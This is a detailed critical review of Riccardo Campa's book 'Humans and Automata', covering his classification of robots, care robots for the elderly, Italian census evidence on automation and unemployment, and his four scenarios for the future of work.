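# Riccardo Campa's "Humans and Automata: A Social Study of Robotics" (2015)

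## The book, its classification of robots and its case for involving sociologists

Riccardo Campa, an Italian sociologist at the Jagiellonian University in Krakow, wrote *Humans and Automata* (2015), a 165-page study of what robots mean for the people who design them, work beside them, live with them and use them in war. Peter Lang published the book as volume 7 of *Beyond Humanism*, a series on transhumanism and posthumanism, two schools of thought about how technology may change what humans are.

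According to AbeBooks' *Riccardo Campa*, a bookseller's biography, Campa took degrees in political science and philosophy at Bologna, served as an officer of the Italian financial police and worked as an investigative journalist in Mantua before moving to Poland on a scholarship in 1996. He founded the Italian Transhumanist Association in 2004 and began working with the defence ministry's Military Center for Strategic Studies in 2010. Both connections are relevant to the book's chapters on robot labour and robot weapons. He became a full professor in 2023 and now writes mostly about science and religion, according to Orbis Idearum's *Riccardo Campa*, a profile in the journal he edits.

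Campa assembled the book from essays he had already published in English or Italian, updating them but leaving some repetition so that each chapter could stand alone. The first chapter, on engineers, covers the history and design of robots. The second, on workers, asks whether automation costs jobs in Italy, and the third, on citizens, describes four possible futures of work. Chapter 4 covers ethical codes for robots and the problems that human-looking machines could raise, and chapter 5 covers military robots. Campa's essay *Workers and Automata* (2014) has the same title and the same four section headings as chapter 2, and his 2016 essay *The Rise of Social Robots* takes some of its ideas from the last section of chapter 1.

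At least two academic journals reviewed the book. Patrycja Kumięga (2016) wrote about it in Polish for a doctoral students' journal at Campa's own university, and Sebastian Trew (2018) in *Acta Sociologica*, the journal of the Scandinavian Sociological Association. In *Social Robots* (2020), Campa counted 36 citations of his own 2016 essay, by both sociologists and engineers, and gave a figure of 136 for Shanyang Zhao's 2006 article on humanoid robots as a medium of communication. Campa returned to social robots and automation in *Still Think Robots Can't Do Your Job?* (2018), another collection of his essays.

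### What counts as an automaton

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* Self-moving machines are much older, and bidt, a German research institute, counts the temple doors of Heron of Alexandria and Su Song's water clock among their ancestors. Campa mainly uses the older and broader term "automaton", which he defines in *Workers and Automata* as any inorganic machine, made by humans, that can carry out tasks humans carry out with their own intelligence. This includes desktop computers, semi-mobile robots, dishwashers and power looms. He concludes that every working automaton has some artificial intelligence, though a refrigerator has less than a PC, much as an insect has less intelligence than a vertebrate.

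There is a case for calling a refrigerator a robot, because its thermostat checks the temperature and switches the cooling on or off, which a person would otherwise have to do. In *HELLO, ROBOT. Design Between Human and Machine*, Ratti and Belleri go further and call anything a robot if it has sensors, some intelligence and actuators (parts that act on the world). By that definition, the thermostat itself is a robot.

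The breadth of Campa's classification also lets him ask the same question about the loom, the welding arm and the office computer: what happens to the people whose task the machine takes over? The question applies whether or not the machine has arms or a mind. The feared answer is technological unemployment, the loss of jobs because machines or software do the work. In *Technological Unemployment. A Brief History of an Idea* (2017), Campa adds it to the frictional (people between jobs), structural (declining trades) and cyclical (temporary slumps) unemployment that economists usually distinguish.

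Campa also draws a political argument from his long view of robots. In the 2014 essay, he complains that roboethics, the study of the ethical problems that arise from designing, building and using robots, arrived late. In his view, the problem began when industrial robots entered the factories. He argues that the ruling classes treated it as a technical matter while assembly-line workers suffered the consequences, and as a universal ethical problem once machines threatened managers and doctors. Defining robots narrowly, as clever machines of the last few decades, makes that history hard to see.

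The writer Venkatesh Rao finds it uninteresting to call a thermostat or a refrigerator light a robot, unless one wants to dismiss the whole category. This objection applies more to Ratti and Belleri than to Campa, who calls the refrigerator an automaton, not a robot. Roboticists at a Robohub roundtable distinguished robots from automata by requiring a robot to have a body and be able to act on its surroundings, which excludes a desktop computer.

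A sliding scale of intelligence, from insect to vertebrate, causes a problem for Campa later in the book, because it doesn't show at what point it starts to make sense to ask who is responsible for a machine's decisions. People ask this about a machine that chooses between actions in situations its makers never foresaw, but not about a refrigerator.

The definition is also too narrow. Kate Foster makes this objection to labour-centred accounts of automation in the introduction to a collection of essays, which the British Society for Literature and Science reviewed in *The Human and the Machine in Literature and Culture* (2026). Foster argues that such accounts assume a capitalist, post-industrial setting and leave out automata that people made as curiosities, artworks or thought experiments. Campa traces automation back to Heron, whose temple doors were at least as much for spectacle as for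 saving labour. He also includes entertainment robots such as a robotic dinosaur, which does not obviously do a human job.

### Sorting robots by use and by design

Campa classifies robots by use as industrial, domestic, entertainment or military. The classification is practical because each use raises its own dispute. Industrial robots raise questions about jobs, domestic and entertainment robots about attachment and deception, and military robots about killing. A machine can also move from one use to another, since an arm that welds car bodies may share most of its parts with one that lifts patients.

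He also distinguishes robots by whether engineers design them from the top down or from the bottom up. A top-down designer starts with reasoning. Takayuki Kanda and Hiroshi Ishiguro, two roboticists whom Campa quotes in the 2016 essay, describe a typical example, a mobile robot that navigates on its own. It scans its surroundings with cameras and lasers, builds a model of them, plans a route from the model, and then moves. If someone shifts a chair, the model is out of date and the robot has to plan again.

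A bottom-up designer starts with perception and movement. This approach developed around Rodney Brooks at MIT, and Maize's magazine article *Simple things are the hardest* gives its three keywords. Situatedness means coping with the real world at roughly human speed, embodiment means having a physical body in it, and emergence is the belief that intelligence arises from many simple parts working together. A small robot of this type can cross the same room without a map. One simple rule keeps it wandering and another turns it away from anything close by. Together, the two rules produce a path around the chair that no part of the machine planned. Unlike the first robot, which senses the room and then makes a plan before moving, this one responds almost directly to what it senses.

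As described so far, neither design distinguishes people from other objects. The planner represents a pedestrian as a shape on the map, and the robot with two rules just steers around them. Kanda and Ishiguro say that robotics long had two streams of research, navigation and manipulation (the work on robot arms), and now needs a third, interaction. Campa brings in the social sciences at this point, and he first has to explain what kind of advice a social scientist may give.

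### Facts, values and the word "social"

In the preface, Campa first explains why he subtitled the book "a social study" and not a sociological one. It covers history, economics, ethics, politics and forecasting, a range that sociologists no longer claim. The discipline's nineteenth-century founders, especially Auguste Comte and Herbert Spencer, intended a science of society as a whole. By 1934 the sociologist Florian Znaniecki was describing its change into an analytic science, in which sociologists study particular data and often mistrust generalisation. Campa also wants to keep the book from turning into an argument about whether sociology is a real science.

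Max Weber, one of sociology's classic authors, separated theories that explain society from theories that judge it, and held that sociology should aim only to explain. Campa thinks others have sometimes taken this separation too far. He reads Weber as talking mainly about the classroom, where students had to listen and a professor who preached at them would commit a kind of moral violence. In books and public lectures, Campa says, Weber allowed social scientists to discuss what should be done.

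He then separates judging means from judging ends. A sociologist can say whether a given means is adequate to an agent's objectives in a particular situation without saying whether those objectives are good. Campa illustrates this with an Italian proverb about a man who wants both a full bottle and a drunk wife. Whether he pours the wine or saves it is not the sociologist's business, but the sociologist can tell him that no plan will get him both. Engineers are in a similar position. They apply physics as social policy applies sociology, and nobody calls them moralists, yet their work is full of values because it changes how people live, often more radically than a social policy does.

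The stricter view deserves more consideration than the preface gives it. Campa quotes its central claim, that facts cannot settle conflicts over values, from the *Oxford Dictionary of Sociology*. This claim supports a strong case for silence about values. Readers who reject an author's politics can still use the findings if the author keeps the two separate; otherwise they have to guess how much of a conclusion rests on data. General readers of a book on robots are also hardly better able to check a professor's claims than students in a lecture hall, so the reason Campa finds in Weber applies beyond classrooms.

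The distinction between means and ends is not clean, either. When two objectives conflict, we can tell from the facts that one must give way, but we have to rank values to choose which. The verdict on a means also depends on which objectives are listed. If a care home meets its budget by replacing its night staff with robots, an analyst who left out the residents' wish for company will report that the means was adequate.

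Campa's partial answer is to judge openly. Chapter 3 contains a section headed "An ethical judgement", which a reader could hardly mistake for a finding. But the section goes beyond the technical role that the preface gives the sociologist, who "does not venture into statements as to what humans ought to do". Its only justification is the freedom that Campa believes Weber granted to book authors. The strict view doesn't disqualify a book like this one, but it does give readers good reason to ask which objectives Campa has assumed in each recommendation.

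### Care robots, and the help that engineers need

In chapter 1, Campa asks sociologists only for technical contributions. He argues that social robotics will soon require systematic collaboration between engineers and social scientists. In the 2016 essay, he uses social scientist Kate Darling's definition of a social robot as a machine with its own body that acts autonomously and engages people's emotions when it interacts with them. This definition excludes industrial robots and ordinary computers but includes Sony's robot dog AIBO and Paro, a therapeutic robot seal.

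Campa's main example is care of the elderly. Ageing populations need more carers, and technology offers new ways to provide care. He cites Priska Flandorfer, who describes robots that remind older people to take their medication and help them prepare food, eat and wash, as well as surveillance systems that detect a fall or a breathing problem and alert a caregiver. People tend to expect physical help from machines and comfort from humans, but social robots provide some of both.

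Some critics object to using machines for comfort. Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that owners of robot pets benefit significantly only if they systematically delude themselves about what the pet is, so it is wrong to make or sell such pets for this purpose. Russell Blackford replied in 2012 that people indulge in a little false sentiment all the time and remain honest in general. The dispute continues. *Social Robots and Society*, a chapter in an open-access book, contrasts researchers who think treating robots as human-like is a mistake and can lead to deception with others who find it useful or fitting.

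Campa suggests that dementia may be a justified exception, because the aim there is to engage and calm patients, and an accurate picture of reality matters less. Blackford's reply doesn't cover this case, because he defends people who half-know that they are pretending, and a patient with advanced dementia may not know. The exception therefore has to rest on benefit to the patient, and the evidence for that is weak. In a 2019 meta-analysis of trials with older adults, which Campa cites in his later paper, Lihui Pu, Wendy Moyle and colleagues found apparent improvements in agitation, anxiety and quality of life, but none were statistically significant. They called for larger and more rigorous trials.

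If engineers are going to build such machines anyway, they need to know whom they are building for. Two tools from human-computer interaction, scenarios and personas, help with this. A scenario is a short story in which one or more actors pursue goals with the objects around them. The actors are usually personas, which are invented but specific users. Personas keep designers from building for an "average user" who doesn't exist.

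Campa takes both definitions from Złotowski, Weiss and Tscheligi, who worked on a robot that finds its way through crowded streets using information from pedestrians. They recorded the age range, profession, education and language skills of selected pedestrians, then interviewed participants about why they had approached those people. One of the most important factors for success was whether the pedestrian was a local.

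The same method applies to designing a care robot that reminds people to take their tablets. One persona might be a widow of 84 who lives alone, hears badly and resents fuss. Another might be a man of 76 with early dementia whose daughter visits at weekends. In the scenario, the robot announces the morning tablet and the user says they have already taken it. The robot could repeat the reminder, check the pillbox or call a nurse. A call to the nurse would insult the widow, and she might unplug the robot. The man's daughter may have bought the robot because it can make that call. An engineer can program any of these responses, but finding out which one suits which user requires interviewing and observing people in their homes, which sociologists are trained to do.

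Campa concludes that engineers will need the systematic help of trained sociologists and psychologists to write personas and scenarios and to "teach" humanoids how to behave. In his 2020 paper, sociologists and psychologists work in one team, observing and describing how people deal with robots, and the team uses the results to build more effective and more humanlike ones. He is asking sociologists to help improve these robots, and he discusses elsewhere in the book whether anyone should make them.

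The example of the widow supports the need for sociological methods better than it supports the need for sociologists. Campa remarks that researchers with an engineering background already have to adopt a sociological or psychological perspective when they create personas, and some engineers may learn to do this well. Bartneck's textbook *Human-Robot Interaction* does list sociology among the contributing disciplines, along with psychology, linguistics and design. Casiddu and Burlando (2024), writing in Italian on human-centred robot design, call for constant dialogue with engineers, psychologists and above all users. Since both works include psychology, psychologists' place in the team looks more secure than sociologists'.

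Campa tried to measure the trend in 2020. He first searched Google's collection of English books for the phrase "social robots", which in 2008 made up 0.0000003649 per cent of 19,482,936,409 words, or about 71 occurrences. On Google Scholar he then found that publications containing the phrase grew steadily from 2000 to 2019, and that those also containing the word "sociology" grew too. He concedes that some of them mention one or both terms only superficially. The presence of both terms in an article is also weak evidence that sociologists and roboticists worked together, and he describes active collaboration between the sciences and the humanities in general as still embryonic. He was surprised to find few publications that pair social robots with social work, since he had expected social robotics to combine more easily with applied sociology.

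Some social workers would rather stay out of robotics. Campa cites a 2019 article whose authors fear that training which reduces social work to repeatable, formulaic tasks prepares the profession for replacement by robots, and that robots cannot understand its commitment to social justice. A sociologist who turns a carer's morning visit into a scenario for a machine also reduces the work in this way, at least to some extent.

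## Whether robots cause unemployment: Campa's Italian evidence

After discussing machines that may one day do a carer's work, the book turns in Chapter 2 to machines that already do jobs such as welding. In *Workers and Automata*, the essay that shares the chapter's title, Campa argues that automation is at least a contributory cause of unemployment in Italy. Many economists would reject even this limited claim. They call the belief that new technology causes lasting unemployment the Luddite fallacy, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century.

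### Two centuries of machines and work

In a 2003 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Productivity and unemployment*, the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that if new technology destroyed jobs, nobody would have one by now, because productivity has risen for two centuries. He also cited the computer industry, which grew as computers became cheaper to make and their prices fell. He conceded that an industry may need fewer workers, at least for a time, if demand is inelastic, meaning that customers buy much the same amount however cheap the product becomes. He thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that this would raise unemployment across a whole economy. He also pointed out that firms tend to fire their least productive workers first, so a slump can raise average productivity without any new machines.

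Campa's first reply, in the companion essay *Technological Growth and Unemployment* (2014), is that Tabarrok reasons by induction, and two hundred years without a catastrophe do not guarantee another year without one. Artificial intelligence might differ from earlier technologies, especially now that globalisation leaves national governments less room to respond. The economist Paul Krugman makes a similar concession when he introduces the history of these fears, saying that it gives context for thinking about AI but cannot be used to predict what will happen next. These points are true but do little to support Campa's case, because anyone who forecasts from experience reasons by induction, including Campa when he extrapolates from Italian censuses.

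Campa has a better reply in *Workers and Automata*. He observes that for more than a century governments made employers shorten the working day, paid benefits to the unemployed, retrained them and bought goods from private firms. In the worst cases they went to war, which also absorbed the unemployed. If these measures kept people in work, the two centuries Tabarrok cites show that societies can adapt to machines, but not that markets will do so without help.

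Economists also disagree about how long adapting takes. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) disputes the claim that British workers waited more than half a century to benefit from industrialisation, and accuses "neo-Luddite" activists of using it to slow AI. The disagreement matters because half a century is longer than most working lives, so workers who lost their trades would gain little from jobs that appeared after such a delay.

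Writers who expect lasting losses give different reasons, some of which could be right even if the total number of jobs never falls. Jeremy Rifkin, whom Campa quotes, thought about workers on assembly and packaging lines, many of whom could barely read and write. The new job that comes with a machine is often looking after it, which may require programming or a degree. Robert Ayres was more worried about pay. In a free market, everyone who wants a job may find one at some wage, but nothing in the theory guarantees that the wage will keep a family, or even one person, out of poverty.

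Luciano Gallino, an Italian sociologist of work, made the most ambitious argument, and Campa relies on it heavily. He argued that a firm with a new machine can make more goods with the same workers while its market grows. Once the market stops growing, the firm makes the same goods with fewer workers and lays people off. Some of them used to find work building the machines, but fewer can under what Gallino called recursive automation, in which machines build the machines too. A country that imports its technology is worse off still, because it loses the old jobs without gaining any in building machines. Gallino reported that over thirty years Italy's national product doubled and its resident population grew by more than six million, while the number of workers rose by only about 400,000, or 2.1 per cent.

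This argument leaves out spending on other goods. A family that already has a washing machine won't buy a second one because the price has dropped, but it can spend the difference on a holiday. Saturated markets for existing goods produce lasting unemployment only if people run out of other things to buy, or if machines supply those too. The argument is plausible for the companies Gallino was writing about, which were Italian companies in mature markets where exporting more was hard, but extending it to the whole economy requires further evidence.

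### What Campa found in the censuses

Campa looked for that evidence in the industrial censuses of Istat, Italy's national statistics office. He compared the spread of automation with the number of people working in factories. Italy is a good place to look because it had more than 50,000 industrial robots, over 100 for every 10,000 industrial workers, and ranked second in Europe and fourth in the world for robot density. Fiat had installed its Robogate welding system as early as 1978. Two men could run the plant, while welding by hand took a hundred.

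Manufacturing employment in Italy grew until 1981 and then fell in the 1991 and 2001 censuses, although the total number of workers rose. Industrial output also rose in the 1980s and 1990s, so Campa doesn't accept that Italian industry was simply disappearing. Factories were making more with fewer people while they installed large numbers of computers and robots. The first results of the 2011 census showed about a million fewer factory workers than in 2001.

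Campa next checks whether those people had gone into making machines. Machinery manufacturers had added 6,150 workers over the decade. Computer and electronics makers had cut jobs, even though the number of such firms had grown. He concludes, reasonably, that the economy had not re-employed its redundant factory workers as machine builders.

A million slightly exaggerates the loss, which Istat's *La struttura del sistema produttivo italiano al 2011* (2013) puts at 919,000. Istat (2014) counted 3,891,983 manufacturing workers at the end of 2011, so roughly one manufacturing job in five had gone. But Istat also found that businesses as a whole employed 711,178 more people than in 2001, an increase of 4.5 per cent. Shops, hotels and restaurants gained 723,000 workers, and services to businesses gained 615,000.

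Economists who speak of a Luddite fallacy expect displaced workers to find jobs somewhere in the economy, not necessarily in building machines. Campa acknowledges that total employment grew, but replies that services are just as open to automation as factories. That may prove true, but service employers were hiring in that decade. Some of the shift from manufacturing to services may also be only a change in classification. If a factory contracts out its cleaning, the cleaners move to services in the statistics, though their work is the same. On the other hand, a new hotel job doesn't help a welder who doesn't get it, and it may pay him less if he does. The growth in services therefore doesn't dispel Rifkin's and Ayres's worries.

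The censuses also count people with jobs but not people looking for them, so we cannot tell from a fall in factory employment how many of those who left found other work, retired or stayed unemployed.

The dates are also a problem. Output clearly rose while employment fell in the 1980s and 1990s, but the loss of nearly a million jobs came in the following decade, and by Campa's own account output also dropped between 2008 and 2010. According to Istat, business employment grew steadily until 2008 and started to fall in 2009. When Istat announced the results in *Un Paese in profonda trasformazione* (2013), it linked the changes among businesses to the economic crisis, globalisation and altered competition.

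Campa acknowledges that his correlation does not establish a cause and calls the statistics "just a starting point". Later in the same essay, he says that all the empirical evidence shows technological unemployment to be "more than a hypothesis". Between the two statements he adds Gallino's reasoning and a history of government intervention, but nothing that separates the effect of machines from that of imports, relocation or recession. In the companion essay, published in the same journal issue, he calls the link between technology and structural unemployment controversial and says that its hypothetical character "must be fully recognized". This second position is right, because the census figures make it plausible that automation contributed to the fall in factory jobs but don't show that it raised unemployment.

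### Separating robots from imports and recession

One way to isolate the effect of robots is to compare places that received many with places that received few. Davide Dottori, an economist at the Bank of Italy, did this for 784 local labour markets between 1991 and 2016. He explains in *Robots and employment* (2020) that nobody has counts of robots by town, so he estimated each area's exposure. For each industry, he multiplied the number of robots added nationally per thousand workers by that industry's share of local jobs in 1991. If car makers added 50 robots per thousand workers, a town with a fifth of its jobs in car making would score 10 from that industry.

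A simple comparison could still mislead, because a firm with many orders may buy robots and hire people at the same time. Dottori therefore predicted Italian robot use from the growth of robots in the same industries in eight other European countries. That growth should reflect advances in technology more than Italian demand. He also controlled for trade with China and eastern Europe and for investment in computing and communications equipment.

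He found no harmful effect on total employment. For manufacturing alone the estimate was negative, but it was only weakly significant or not statistically significant once he allowed for trade and computing. If the estimate is taken at face value, robots account for about 17 per cent of the decline in manufacturing employment over 25 years. That roughly fits the phrase "contributory cause", though only for factory jobs.

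Dottori then followed people who worked in manufacturing in 1993. Those in an industry at the 75th percentile of robot exposure worked 93 more days over the next 23 years, or about four more a year, than those in an industry at the 25th. The whole gain came from staying longer with the same employer. Workers from exposed industries who left manufacturing worked somewhat less, and earned less in total, than similar leavers from other industries. Dottori could not rule out that firms kept their abler workers, because his data did not include education.

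Some of his lesser results support Rifkin and Ayres. Manual workers rarely moved into white-collar jobs, which accounted for only 7 per cent of the days they later worked. Among those who did switch, greater exposure to robots was associated with less employment. Manual workers in exposed industries mostly gained job security, while office staff and managers gained higher pay, so robots may have widened the wage gap.

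The adjustment fell mainly on newcomers. The share of people entering work who went into manufacturing fell from 24.1 per cent in 1993 to 16.2 per cent in 2016, and Dottori attributes about a fifth of this drop to robots. These figures cover only young people who found jobs, so they don't show whether robots added to youth unemployment, though Campa, who begins from the fact that Italy had the highest rate in the G7, might see support in them.

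In a second study, *Robots, Trade and Employment in Italian Local Labour Systems* (2020), Paba, Solinas and colleagues used the same 1991, 2001 and 2011 censuses as Campa to compare 686 local areas, considering robots, computing and imports together. Over the twenty years, manufacturing lost 1.5 million workers while total employment grew by 1.9 million. Robots had no negative effect on local employment and, in most of their estimates, were associated with faster job growth. Net imports from Asia, above all from China, clearly reduced employment. They attribute the heavy factory losses after 2001 mainly to the recession at the end of the decade. Their method was simpler than Dottori's and lacked his correction for demand, so the association with growth may arise because thriving areas bought more robots. The results are still awkward for Campa, because his own data, when divided by place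 and cause, point to imports and the recession.

Istat's *9° Censimento dell’industria e dei servizi e Censimento delle istituzioni non profit* (2013) lists textiles, clothing and footwear among the industries that lost workers fastest, but Dottori found that robot use in textiles was negligible.

These findings don't prove that robots are harmless everywhere. Paba and colleagues cite an American study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who estimated that each robot eliminated about 6.2 jobs, and a German study in which each robot replaced two manufacturing jobs but growth in service jobs offset the loss. Dottori suggests that Italy resembles Germany because it protects existing employees more strongly than the United States does and has more manufacturing. Comparisons between towns also miss any effect that is the same in every town. Both Italian studies count industrial robots, programmable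 arms that weld or pack, whereas Campa's automata include every office computer. Paba and colleagues did find some evidence that investment in computing and software increased local employment.

Less is known about individual firms. Bisio, Cuzzola and colleagues (2023), in *Automation, firm-level employment and industry dynamics*, note that most Italian research concerns workers exposed to robots and does not measure which companies adopted them. Italy could therefore have the same pattern that economists have found in Spain and France, where firms with robots hired and their competitors without robots shrank. Gallino expected few new jobs in building robots, and he may have been right, but GLO's *Stop worrying and love the robot* (2021) found that robotisation in Italy created new work for robot operators.

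### The ministry's forecast for 2020

Campa applied his thesis to an official forecast. In 2011 Italy's labour ministry projected that between 23.3 and 24.9 million people would have jobs in 2020, while the number available to work would shrink to between 23 and 23.6 million. To fill the gap, it planned for about 100,000 immigrant workers a year until 2015 and 260,000 a year after that. Campa objected that the ministry had overlooked the economic crisis, the relocation of factories and, above all, automation. If he was right about automation, he wrote, the error was "macroscopic". He asked what would become of the immigrants once robots replaced nurses and bricklayers.

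Employment in 2020 is a poor test of this, because the pandemic closed businesses that year regardless of whether they used robots. A shortfall in earlier years could equally have come from the crisis that Campa himself mentions. His reason for expecting an error, the ministry's neglect of robots, is easier to examine. In data up to 2016, past the middle of the forecast period, Dottori found no sign that robots had reduced total employment. The spread of robots in Italy had slowed considerably with the recession. The ministry may well have misjudged the economy, but its neglect of robots seems to have mattered little up to 2016.

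### Artificial intelligence and the professions

Dottori warned against assuming that his results would hold in future, since cheaper and more flexible robots could spread faster and have different effects. The Banca d'Italia has since repeated that robot use in Italy is not correlated with employment but is positively correlated with productivity. It expects AI to extend automation further, which might partly make up for a shrinking working-age population, but it considers the overall effect on the demand for labour hard to assess. Dottori's data cover industrial robots and end in 2016, so they are a weak guide to the effects of AI that can do tasks such as drafting contracts. The Italian findings therefore count against Campa's account of the past much more than against his fears for the future.

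Campa already had such work in mind in 2014. One of his examples is a tile-painting robot near Salerno. An optical system records a master potter's uneven brush strokes, and the robot uses them to produce tiles that are all different. In the companion essay he also cites a 2013 column in which Krugman argued that education had solved the problems of earlier mechanisation but might not do so this time, because the new machines threaten educated workers too.

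This is the background to Campa's complaint that the ruling classes saw job losses as a technical matter, not an ethical one, until machines threatened managers and doctors. He says Karl Marx would probably make this point if he were alive. Krugman's column partly fits the pattern, since he was alarmed by the threat to people who had spent years and a lot of money acquiring their skills.

But Campa offers no evidence about when elites became concerned or why, and roboethics could have arrived late for another reason. The experts he quotes are asking who is responsible when a robot that learns and makes its own decisions injures someone. That question hardly arose with a paint-spraying arm, regardless of whose job it took. The history he describes also weakens his argument. Governments spent a century shortening hours and paying benefits, so they had recognized that unemployment among factory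 workers was more than a technical matter, even if some of them acted mainly from fear of revolt.

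## Four futures of work and the one Campa prefers

Chapter 3 moves from how machines have already affected jobs to what could happen if machines took most of them. In *Technological Growth and Unemployment*, his essay on the same subject, Campa assumes "tentatively" that Krugman and other worried writers are right. He then uses scenario analysis, working out several possible futures from stated assumptions instead of predicting one.

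### How Campa builds the scenarios

Campa complains that many forecasters, especially engineers, treat technology as the cause and society as the effect. Engineers know how machines work, but they tend to underestimate politics. Governments also shape technology, and a forecast can help bring about what it predicts, which the sociologist Robert Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy. Campa thinks the future depends heavily on what powerful people believe when they make crucial decisions, so he classifies their beliefs.

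The usual division into lovers and haters of technology is too crude here. Marx, for instance, thought the technology was good and the economic system bad. In *Workers and Automata*, Campa calls Luddism and anti-Luddism two faces of the same coin, because both sides argue about the machines and ignore the system that uses them.

Campa therefore combines four two-way choices. People may favour technological growth ("growthism") or oppose it ("degrowthism"). They may keep the political and economic system or change it. They may leave technology to develop spontaneously or direct it through industrial policy, and they may leave incomes to the market or redistribute them. Campa sets a demanding standard for system change, based on two demands in the *Communist Manifesto*. In the United States and the European Union, changing the system would require nationalising the central banks and making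 all citizens owners of the robotised industries.

| Scenario | Technology | System | Development | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned end of work | Growth | Unchanged | Spontaneous | Market |
| Planned end of robots | Degrowth | Changed | Programmed | Social |
| Unplanned end of robots | Degrowth | Unchanged | Spontaneous | Market or social |
| Planned end of work | Growth | Changed | Programmed | Social |

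### Moravec's forecast

Campa's account of the unplanned end of work relies on Hans Moravec, a roboticist and supporter of capitalism who described in 1993 what might happen if governments did nothing. Moravec expected four generations of universal robots in the first four decades of this century. The second would be able to do many jobs outside factories, the third would compete with people in every sector, and the fourth would be superhuman.

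Moravec thought that shorter working hours, which had helped societies cope with earlier machines, would not be enough this time, because robots would reduce the average working day to practically nothing. Campa adds that governments can limit hours but can't make firms hire people to do nothing. Service jobs would not last either. A hairdresser depends on customers who earn their money in primary industries, and she would lose that income once those workers were replaced by robots, which don't buy services.

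In what Moravec calls the ridiculous extreme, robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford. In a less extreme version, a few shareholders live off the machines while most people barely get by, many of them by serving the rich, much as people once served feudal lords.

The feudal outcome is more believable than the full warehouses, because owners would hardly keep making goods they couldn't sell. They could instead have robots build yachts and private hospitals for one another, and the economy could carry on without most of the population. That would be worse for workers than a collapse, which would at least give the owners a selfish reason to share.

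Moravec also expected the prices of basic goods to plummet, which would help anyone who still had a small income. *Massive technological unemployment without redistribution* (Chomanski, 2019) makes a case for cautious optimism about such a future. But people with no income cannot buy even cheap goods. Moravec doubted that educated workers would accept serfdom and thought they would "vote to change the system".

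### Banning robots, or losing them by accident

Campa next imagines a government that bans AI to save jobs. Its craftsmen have to compete with better and cheaper goods that robots make abroad, so companies fail and unemployment rises. The government can close its borders, but then smugglers bring in foreign machines, the police have to fight the smugglers, and more advanced countries can overthrow the regime. A worldwide ban would remove that threat, but a few countries could defeat it by refusing to join. Only a dominant power could force them to join, and Campa thinks no country that rejects the most powerful technologies can stay dominant. Even a world empire would have to burn books, arrest or kill scientists, and watch for bright children who might rediscover what it had destroyed.

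The argument is persuasive against a total ban, and Campa says that the solution is impracticable "in its extreme forms". The argument is much weaker against partial limits. A government could keep robots out of nursing or primary teaching without losing much trade, because few patients or pupils can go abroad for a cheaper service. Limiting a technology also does not always require destroying knowledge. Campaigners for a moratorium on robotic weapons, for example, do not ask for this.

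Campa also attributes to his opponents the argument "If technology is bad, ban it!", which few of them would recognise as their own. David Noble, who wrote in defence of the Luddites, held that they did not fear machines as such. They could starve, attack the factory owners or break the machines, and breaking the machines was the mildest option. Noble objected to computers because employers had used them to deskill, discipline and displace workers.

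Other critics start from the environment. Méda (2019), in *Three scenarios for the future of work*, compares the dismantling of labour law, an end to employment through automation, and an "environmental transition", which she argues is compatible with the need to act on climate change. People who share this concern can ask how much an economy should produce before considering whether robots should do the work. They may also want shorter hours, which Campa counts among the benefits of growth. Juliet Schor, whom he cites on working hours before industrialisation, wrote an essay called *Why Solving Climate Change Requires Working Less*.

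A country can also lose its robots even if its leaders want to keep them. Campa's example is austerity after the 2008 financial crisis. He follows the economist Robert Boyer, who argued that a private credit boom, not lax public spending, caused the crisis, so cutting public spending would not cure it. Campa believed that such policies were already deindustrialising Italy. Dottori's data partly support him because they show robots spreading more slowly, but the number of robots was still increasing.

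Redistribution could have the same result. If a government taxes robot owners to give everyone an income, voters may demand so much that the firms can no longer compete and have to close, leaving the whole population with nothing. Campa thinks a government that neither owns industry nor controls its central bank may be unable to rescue them.

### Making every citizen an owner

Campa prefers the planned end of work, a future in which citizens own the robotic industries. He takes the idea from Moravec, who credited it to James Albus, head of automation at the US National Bureau of Standards. In the early 1980s Albus suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Most people would live on the income, and those who squandered their stock could work for others. Campa expects citizens would then care more about electing good managers than good members of parliament.

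An example with invented numbers shows how the methods of distribution differ. A country has 1,000 citizens, ten of whom own its only robot factory. The factory sells goods for 10 million a year and spends 4 million on energy, materials and a few supervisors, leaving a profit of 6 million. Under market distribution, each owner receives 600,000 and the other 990 citizens receive none of the profit. If the government takes half the profit in tax and divides it equally, every citizen gets 3,000 and each owner keeps another 300,000. If all citizens hold equal shares in the factory, everyone gets 6,000.

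Suppose the profit falls to 2 million. Citizens with equal shares get 2,000 each and the factory stays open. If voters have fixed the tax-funded income at 3,000 each, the payments cost 3 million, more than the factory earns, and it fails. Campa sees this danger in taxation, but it comes from promising a fixed payment. A tax of half the profit would raise 1 million in the bad year, and everyone would get 1,000.

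The example leaves out how the 990 citizens acquire their shares. If the state buys them, it has to find the money first. If it confiscates them, investors who see the law coming may take their money elsewhere. Campa's concern about the transition is mainly about working hours. He expects governments to shorten the working week without cutting pay, and firms to threaten to leave. Countries might then withdraw from the global market for a time. He thinks an advanced country with enough energy and scientists could survive this.

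Campa argues that firms that use mostly machines could no longer frighten governments by threatening to sack thousands of people. But they could still threaten to move their profits elsewhere. A country that pays its citizens from those profits would have good reason to fear this, at least until the citizens owned the firms.

Someone would also have to supervise the machines, and Campa asks why these "irreplaceable" workers should work when others need not. He suggests either paying them a salary on top of the citizen's income (a regular payment to everyone) or sharing the work through a few hours of compulsory civil or military service each week.

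Campa cites Schor's estimates for medieval England to show that a life with little work is realistic. They include 175 working days a year for servile labourers and no more than 150 for peasant families "on their land". The second figure covers only work on the family's land, and a family could do plenty of other work at home or for a lord. The estimates make a shorter working year look feasible, but they provide little evidence about a life without work.

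### Who has a claim on the gains

Campa's ethical argument is that science and technology are collective products. A Japanese company could not have conceived a quantum computer without Democritus, Galileo, Leibniz and many others. Workers also pay for research through their taxes, and he thinks it is unfair to make them finance their own marginalisation. In *Human Right to Work and Humanlike AI at Work* (2025), he adds an argument based on Rousseau. Early humans could hunt, build and farm where they liked, but children born today find that other people own or control almost everything. He therefore asks governments to guarantee everyone work or a living.

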